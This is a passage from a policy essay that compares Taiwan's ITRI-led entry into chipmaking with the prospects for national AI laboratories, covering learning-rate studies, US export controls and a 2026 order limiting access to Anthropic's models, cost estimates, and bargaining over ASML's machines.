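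France's Plan Calcul, which Tadepalli uses as a warning, began in 1966 and created a national computer company, CII. Some of CII's early products were American designs made under licence, so its failure was not due to a refusal to learn from foreigners. CII tried to compete with IBM, the market leader, across a range of computers, and relied heavily on orders from the French state. After about ten years the government merged it with Honeywell-Bull, an American-controlled rival. ITRI, by contrast, began with watch chips, which mattered much less to the leading companies.

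| Programme | Foreign technology | People trained | Main customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRI and UMC | RCA's chip process | About 36 engineers at RCA | Watch and telephone makers | Commercial chip industry |
| Bharat Electronics | Philips, then RCA | Unclear | Indian government | Left chipmaking |
| Semiconductor Complex Limited | American Microsystems, with help from Rockwell and Hitachi | Indian graduates; training abroad unclear | Space and nuclear programmes | Small state producer |
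| ETRI | Ericsson and other suppliers | ETRI's own staff | Korean telephone network | Exchanges made by Korean firms |
| Chartered Semiconductor | American partners | Unclear | Fabless companies | Mid-sized foundry, later sold |
| Plan Calcul | American computer designs | Unclear | Largely the French state | Merged with a rival |

### ITRI's record in disk drives

ITRI also tried to build other industries, and Noble studied one failure, hard disk drives, and one success, CD-ROM drives.

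In 1984 and 1985 ITRI organised five electronics companies into a consortium to develop a hard disk drive, with a government subsidy of about $500,000. ITRI did most of the research, and the companies brought little skill of their own. The prototypes were obsolete by the time they were ready. Six significant producers set up in Taiwan over the next few years, some using ITRI's designs, and all eventually failed. Output fell from about 160,000 drives in 1990 to fewer than 8,000 in 1994.

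Some of these companies had the same advantages that people now credit for the success in chips. Magtron bought an ageing American design for $250,000, much as ITRI had licensed an ageing process, but customers returned many of the 8,000 drives it made. Local officials said that Taiwan Priam, the subsidiary of a Californian company, reached a yield of 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in America. It still closed when its parent ran into trouble.

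Noble attributes the failure to the product itself. Making hard disks required a lot of capital, and the basic design and key parts kept changing. Taiwan's small firms waited for new Japanese parts to become cheaper, and by the time they started production, the most profitable part of the product's life was over.

CD-ROM drives needed less capital than hard disks and had a stable standard. A disc held about 650 megabytes, and every new drive had to read old discs. By the late 1990s a faster model could appear every three months, but firms didn't have to relearn the basic product each time. ITRI moved its effort from hard disks to CD-ROMs in 1993 and transferred technology to more than 20 firms. Taiwanese companies' share of world production rose from 1 per cent in 1994 to 34 per cent in 1998.

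ITRI also improved Taiwanese companies' bargaining position. Japanese companies had reason to withhold their technology until they had moved on to the next product. Once ITRI had working prototypes, Taiwanese competitors were going to appear anyway, so the Japanese companies had less reason to refuse to sell them parts. Some luck also helped, since the Japanese companies sold parts partly because they wrongly expected DVDs to replace CD-ROMs soon.

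Noble considers the government's willingness to give up on hard disks a strength. It offered research support and small subsidies but refused to make state-controlled banks lend to the industry. Taiwan's main development bank consulted venture capital firms, which advised against investing. Money and engineers moved to products with better prospects.

The government intervened more heavily in chips. Noble thinks saving the hard disk industry would have required production by a state company or ITRI itself, heavy finance for a national champion, or large subsidies for foreign investors. The government had already gone some way towards financing a national champion with TSMC, by buying many of its shares and letting it use ITRI's plant. Technical help was enough for CD-ROMs, but ITRI's record gives little reason to think it would have been enough for chips.

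### What research on chipmaking says about learning

If experience stays within the company that acquires it, a newcomer gains little from a licence and must learn almost everything itself. Goldberg and colleagues try to measure how far experience spreads. They use 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 to a quarterly survey in which fabless companies reported what they paid foundries, how many wafers they bought, and the technical details of each order. The responses cover about a fifth of the wafers that fabless companies bought worldwide.

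The survey doesn't record foundries' costs, so the economists infer them from prices with a model of supply and demand. They allow for wages, quality, competition and differences between countries, and then estimate how costs fall as producers gain experience. Leaving out a small constant, their model defines experience as:

experience = own output with this process + 0.18 × own output with other processes + 0.14 × other producers' output with this process

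Cost is proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.36, so each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 22 per cent (2^−0.36 ≈ 0.78). Economists call this percentage the learning rate. The estimated rate is just 4.5 per cent if the model counts only a producer's own output with the same process. It rises to 12.4 per cent when the model includes the producer's other processes, and to 22.3 per cent when it also includes producers in other countries.

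These results reverse those of an earlier version of the paper (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), which found very little learning within a single process generation and more across a company's different generations. The learning rates in that version were also much lower, at 3.4 and 4.7 per cent before counting learning across borders, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). Goldberg concluded in the Taipei Times that learning was specific more to the firm than to the process generation, so TSMC's new plant in Arizona could succeed by drawing on its parent's experience. In the 2026 version, learning is strongest within one producer and one process generation. A wafer made with the same process adds more than five times as much experience as one made with a different process.

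The newer estimates are fairly encouraging for transfers between unrelated companies. In the model, if producers elsewhere have made a million wafers with a process, a newcomer starts with the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of its own experience. If the others then made no more, the newcomer's costs would fall by 22 per cent once it had made 140,000 wafers itself. One argument for starting with an older process is that producers have usually had more time to build up this shared experience. But only part of what a company learns carries over to the next process, so it has to keep investing and relearning, as ITRI's engineers found after the RCA licence.

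The model does not show how knowledge crosses borders. It might come through licences, hired engineers, customers who use several foundries, or equipment makers such as ASML. A government can't assume that a newcomer will receive this knowledge automatically, because companies that own advanced technology can refuse to share it.

There are also reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as one producer and cannot separate UMC from TSMC. The evidence for learning across borders is largely the low prices that later entrants charge. Temporary subsidies for new producers could also lower those prices, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, although they find the same pattern in several countries. The data also begin almost 30 years after the RCA licence, by which time specialised suppliers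 and fabless customers had made it easier for knowledge to spread.

### Reasoning from one famous success

Goldberg and colleagues say that every successful follower they know of used aggressive industrial policy early on. This suggests that such policy may be necessary, but doesn't show how often it works. If 20 governments tried to build a chip industry and four succeeded, every success would have had a government programme behind it, but a new programme would have only a one in five chance of succeeding. To estimate the odds, researchers would need a list of all the attempts, including laboratories that closed with little notice.

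UMC, the CD-ROM firms and Korea's telephone exchange are better guides than TSMC to what a competent state laboratory might achieve. They are evidence that the method can work for more than one product and in more than one country, if a supplier is willing to provide the technology and customers can pay for the next round of investment, but not that it is likely to produce another TSMC.

Chintay Shih also warns against looking for a single cause. Yu reports that he spoke of six decades of learning at an industry anniversary in Hsinchu in late 2026, and didn't credit any one breakthrough, company or technology cycle. Those six decades began in the mid-1960s, before ITRI existed. Chyn said much the same when he accepted his honour from ITRI, saying there are "no shortcuts" to excellence in chipmaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC executive says 'no shortcuts' to chipmaking excellence*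 (2026).

A slow method can arguably still be copied. ITRI was selling watch chips within a few years of the RCA licence, and UMC was in production six years after it, so a country doesn't have to wait 60 years for a useful industry. But it does have to keep paying for new technology long after the first success. Taiwan's government could plan that far ahead partly because, until the early 1990s, the ruling party faced little electoral competition. A government that expects to lose office within a few years would need some other way to protect the programme.

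## Does AI today resemble chipmaking in 1976?

ITRI learned chipmaking cheaply because RCA taught it an old process and watchmakers bought the chips it made with that process. A government that wants an AI equivalent of ITRI needs to know whether an established AI company would teach newcomers an older technology, and whether customers would buy what they made with it.

### Finding a seller

RCA licensed its process because it needed money and was past its best years as a chipmaker. The leading AI companies have much less reason to teach their methods to anyone, and the American government can restrict what they sell abroad.

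In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips and models. Under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials would normally approve chip sales to a country until it reached a fixed allocation, then refuse them. Companies would also need permission to send the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but open-weight models were exempt. Eighteen favoured countries were exempt from the chip limits, according to Bhandari. They included Taiwan, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes, but not India.

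The Commerce Department later said it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce requirements due to take effect in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But Bhandari reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, does not consider the withdrawal legally complete.

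The next restriction did take effect. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as Brookings explains, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on security, but kept the right to reimpose it. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

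In 1976 the American government was willing to let firms share technology with allies, and Taiwan benefited, but in June 2026 allies lost access along with everyone else.

Still, ITRI never had access to the leading edge either, and learned from RCA, which had fallen behind. The closest equivalent today would be a skilled AI company in a weak competitive position. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) mentions two possible examples: xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic, and Meta, whose AI laboratory has had internal troubles. It cites them as evidence that being second is not worthwhile, and does not suggest that either would teach a foreign government.

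Current deals between AI companies and governments offer something different from the training RCA sold. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes agreements such as OpenAI's Stargate projects, which concern data centres and access to models, and mentions no training in how to build a model. Commercial partnerships can teach a good deal about using AI. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, will give Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it. But RCA let ITRI's engineers run its production line at night, and none of these arrangements offers comparable experience in building models.

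Governments could instead hire people who already have the knowledge. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that researchers who change employers take their methods with them, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Taiwan gained in a similar way from engineers who came home from American companies. Hiring would cost far more now, since Leicht expects senior researchers to want $5 million to $8 million a year each. He also thinks this approach could soon stop working, because laboratories are keeping their teams more separate and AI systems are taking over work that people used to discuss with colleagues elsewhere.

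### How much a newcomer can learn alone

A country can now get a working AI model without a licence or a teacher. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez 2024) lists seven governments that were supporting national models by late 2024, most of them open. Singapore's SEA-LION project, with a budget of about $52 million, trained its first models from scratch. It built the second version on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2, adding text in Southeast Asian languages. The second version generally handled those languages better than other open models.

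An open-weight model is more like a finished chip that the buyer may modify than like RCA's process. A team that adapts one learns to prepare local data and adjust the model's behaviour. It gets little practice in assembling the original training data, keeping thousands of processors working together, or choosing which experiments to run with scarce computing time. Published papers help with all of these, but much of the skill is still tacit if Leicht is right that success depends heavily on leaders' "research taste". He wants most of the engineers in his proposed laboratory to have worked at a leading AI laboratory.

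South Korea's record suggests that a country can get quite far without such a transfer. Brookings reports that a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI included eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. They are not as good as the best American and Chinese models, but Korean developers also have far less money and computing power, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from missing know-how.

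Catching up is also harder in AI than it was in chipmaking because AI systems now do much of the work of building new ones, while RCA's process could not design its successor. Leicht says that AI agents write and run code inside the leading laboratories, and that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. A newcomer with weaker agents would therefore improve more slowly than the leaders. Leicht's proposed laboratory would spend $3 billion on foreign agents in its first 18 months, if American companies agreed to sell access.

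### A market for older models

Taiwan's own language model shows how hard it is to find an AI equivalent of ITRI's watch chips.

The National Science and Technology Council, which runs much of Taiwan's research policy, launched the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in 2023. Chavez puts its budget at $7.4 million. Its developers further trained Meta's open Llama models on Taiwanese text, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. An unrelated model from Taiwan's national academy showed a practical risk of foreign training data when users asked it for the date of National Day and it gave 1 October, which is China's.

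The council released the first version for commercial use in May 2024. It has since redirected the project from competing with models such as GPT-4 and Claude to supporting Taiwanese industries, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan's Sovereign AI Push*. Public bodies now provide computing power and tools that companies use to train models and test applications. In November 2025 the council showed trial uses in health care, education, farming and commercial services. A market may develop from these trials, but ITRI's plant had a large one within about two years of starting production.

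One difficulty is that AI users can often switch easily to a better model. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are very cheap to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. The remaining case is for uses where buyers care about local data or who controls the system. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, distinguishes between tasks for which "good enough" AI will do and tasks that need frontier models, and says that many national plans do not yet specify which tasks belong in each group.

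Leicht goes further in *The Moonshot*, arguing that a national developer a few months behind the frontier solves almost nothing. If the United States keeps the best models to itself, the developer can't copy them, and being in second place won't protect anyone. If the United States sells access to them, importing them is cheaper than developing models at home.

The June restriction fits neither case neatly. It lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's other models available, so a national model of similar quality would have added little. A wider or longer cut-off would make a fallback more useful, and Leicht himself recommends in *Import Imperatives* that allies maintain a developer behind the frontier for this purpose. But a fallback used only in emergencies earns little, whereas ITRI's watch chips brought in revenue and helped persuade the government to pay for the next step.

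Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments should worry less about who makes the technology. In a Taipei lecture in December 2025, he argued that AI resembles electricity and computers, which brought countries lasting economic advantages as their use spread. Taiwan succeeded in chips, he said, by using foreign inventions to build manufacturing skill and a dense network of suppliers. For AI, he recommended vocational training, applied skills and support for universities below the top tier, so that small firms and traditional manufacturers could use it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan must look beyond TSMC for economic future* (2025).

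Ding's evidence included a comparison of the United States and China based on the 2020 Global Innovation Index. Their average rankings were close for innovation (11.9 for the United States and 13.8 for China) but far apart for spreading technology through the economy (about 18 and 47). The data predate today's AI models, so they are weak evidence about AI adoption.

TAIDE's new purpose is close to what Ding recommends. Bhandari objects that a country building applications on foreign models assumes it will keep getting those models on fair terms. A government could cut off access, or AI companies could bundle their models with their own applications and squeeze out local developers.

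### The price of catching up

ITRI's whole project cost about $10 million. Leicht estimates that a frontier laboratory outside the United States would cost $500 billion over four years, or 50,000 times as much. American prices have risen roughly sixfold since 1976, so after adjusting for inflation, the laboratory would cost more than 8,000 times as much.

His figures break down as follows:

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
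|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his computing figures could be well off, though he thinks the order of magnitude is right. He says the project could serve either as a plan or as proof that nobody will carry it out, and he expects governments to refuse.

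The comparison with ITRI is uneven, because ITRI paid to start near the bottom of chipmaking, while Leicht estimates the cost of a place at the top of AI. Starting near the bottom is still cheap. TAIDE cost less than ITRI's project even before adjusting for inflation, and the Dutch government's model, GPT-NL, had a budget of about $15 million. But moving up has become very expensive. Taiwan could advance in chipmaking by paying for one new plant at a time, whereas five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings.

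Taiwan's current plans are tiny by comparison. Its government has set out ten AI infrastructure projects, and BowerGroupAsia reports a proposed 2026 budget of about $1 billion, which needs approval from the opposition-controlled legislature. The goals for 2040 include 500,000 AI-related jobs and a place among the top five countries for computing power. The first step was a national computing centre in Tainan, which opened in December 2025 and uses Nvidia's chips. According to the Taipei Times, it and a second centre should have a combined capacity of 23 megawatts by 2029. That is less than half of one per cent of the 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts Leicht's laboratory would need.

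A newcomer to AI might learn faster than ITRI did. UMC began production six years after the RCA licence, while Leicht thinks a well-funded project could build a basic model within months of its first computers coming online and reach the frontier about two years after launch. But it would have to catch up with leaders who are also speeding up. He therefore rejects a smaller version, which he thinks would use up public money without giving its owners a strategic asset. ITRI took almost the opposite approach, making modest products that were worthwhile partly because each prepared people for the next.

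In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a cheaper first step. Middle powers would form a coalition and bargain for access to frontier models using what they already control, including ASML's machines in the Netherlands, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. The United States might break up the coalition by offering individual members better terms, but it could do the same to Leicht's project. Members would learn whether the coalition could hold together before spending $500 billion, and if it did, they could later use it to build a laboratory.

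This plan is cheaper, but trying it first carries a risk that the reply does not address. Leicht's laboratory would need the same bargaining power to keep buying American chips, and the Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use that power only once before its customers find other suppliers. A coalition that used its best threat to gain access to models might have little left to protect a laboratory's supply of chips.

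### What control of a chokepoint brings

Both plans assume that the United States would give way to protect its supply of essential equipment. The World Economic Forum article assumes something similar when it credits ASML with "effective veto power" over part of the AI supply chain.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing former American and Dutch officials who had negotiated over ASML's exports to China. The talks ran from 2022 to 2024 and concerned deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes. The United States wanted the Dutch to restrict sales, and interviewees said the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

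The Dutch seem to have had less power than first appeared. The United States did restrict its own equipment makers first, which one American official called a "down payment", and ASML kept shipping immersion machines to China for months after the Dutch controls began. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew some of ASML's licences in January 2024 after the Americans objected to the volume of shipments.

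The United States also had a stronger tool throughout, the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. Dylan asked why officials had not used it sooner. The Americans' main reason was that the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with allies. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several regretted not having pushed harder.

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs more than a product that others can't replace. Losing the product must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the middle power, which must also be able to withstand retaliation in other areas, such as finance or defence. The Netherlands could not meet these conditions, partly because ASML depends on America too. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines. The officials interviewed may play down their past worries.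 The Dutch also don't appear to have threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so nobody knows what such a threat would have achieved. Even so, the interviews are better evidence about bargaining power than ASML's market share.

Taiwan's position in chipmaking has brought it mixed results. Bhandari says the countries exempt from the 2025 chip limits included major semiconductor hubs, so TSMC's importance probably helped Taiwan. But the June 2026 order made no exception for Taiwanese users, and TSMC's success has also drawn tariff threats from the United States. *台股失守3萬7* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site SETN, reports that in November 2026 President Trump complained that Taiwan had taken the chip business and threatened tariffs of up to 200 per cent on imported chips in two years' time. He said TSMC was investing in America to avoid tariffs.

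In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for American plants, including several for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Liu (2026), in *TSMC boosts US manufacturing as Taiwan chip designers wait on moving production*, attributes that decision to demand from American customers, so political pressure may be only part of the explanation. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reports that the company added a further $100 billion on 4 December, as Trump visited its Arizona site, and that this could bring the total there to $365 billion.

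After the July announcement, Taiwan's government promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had said that the United States was unlikely to match the company's production capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).
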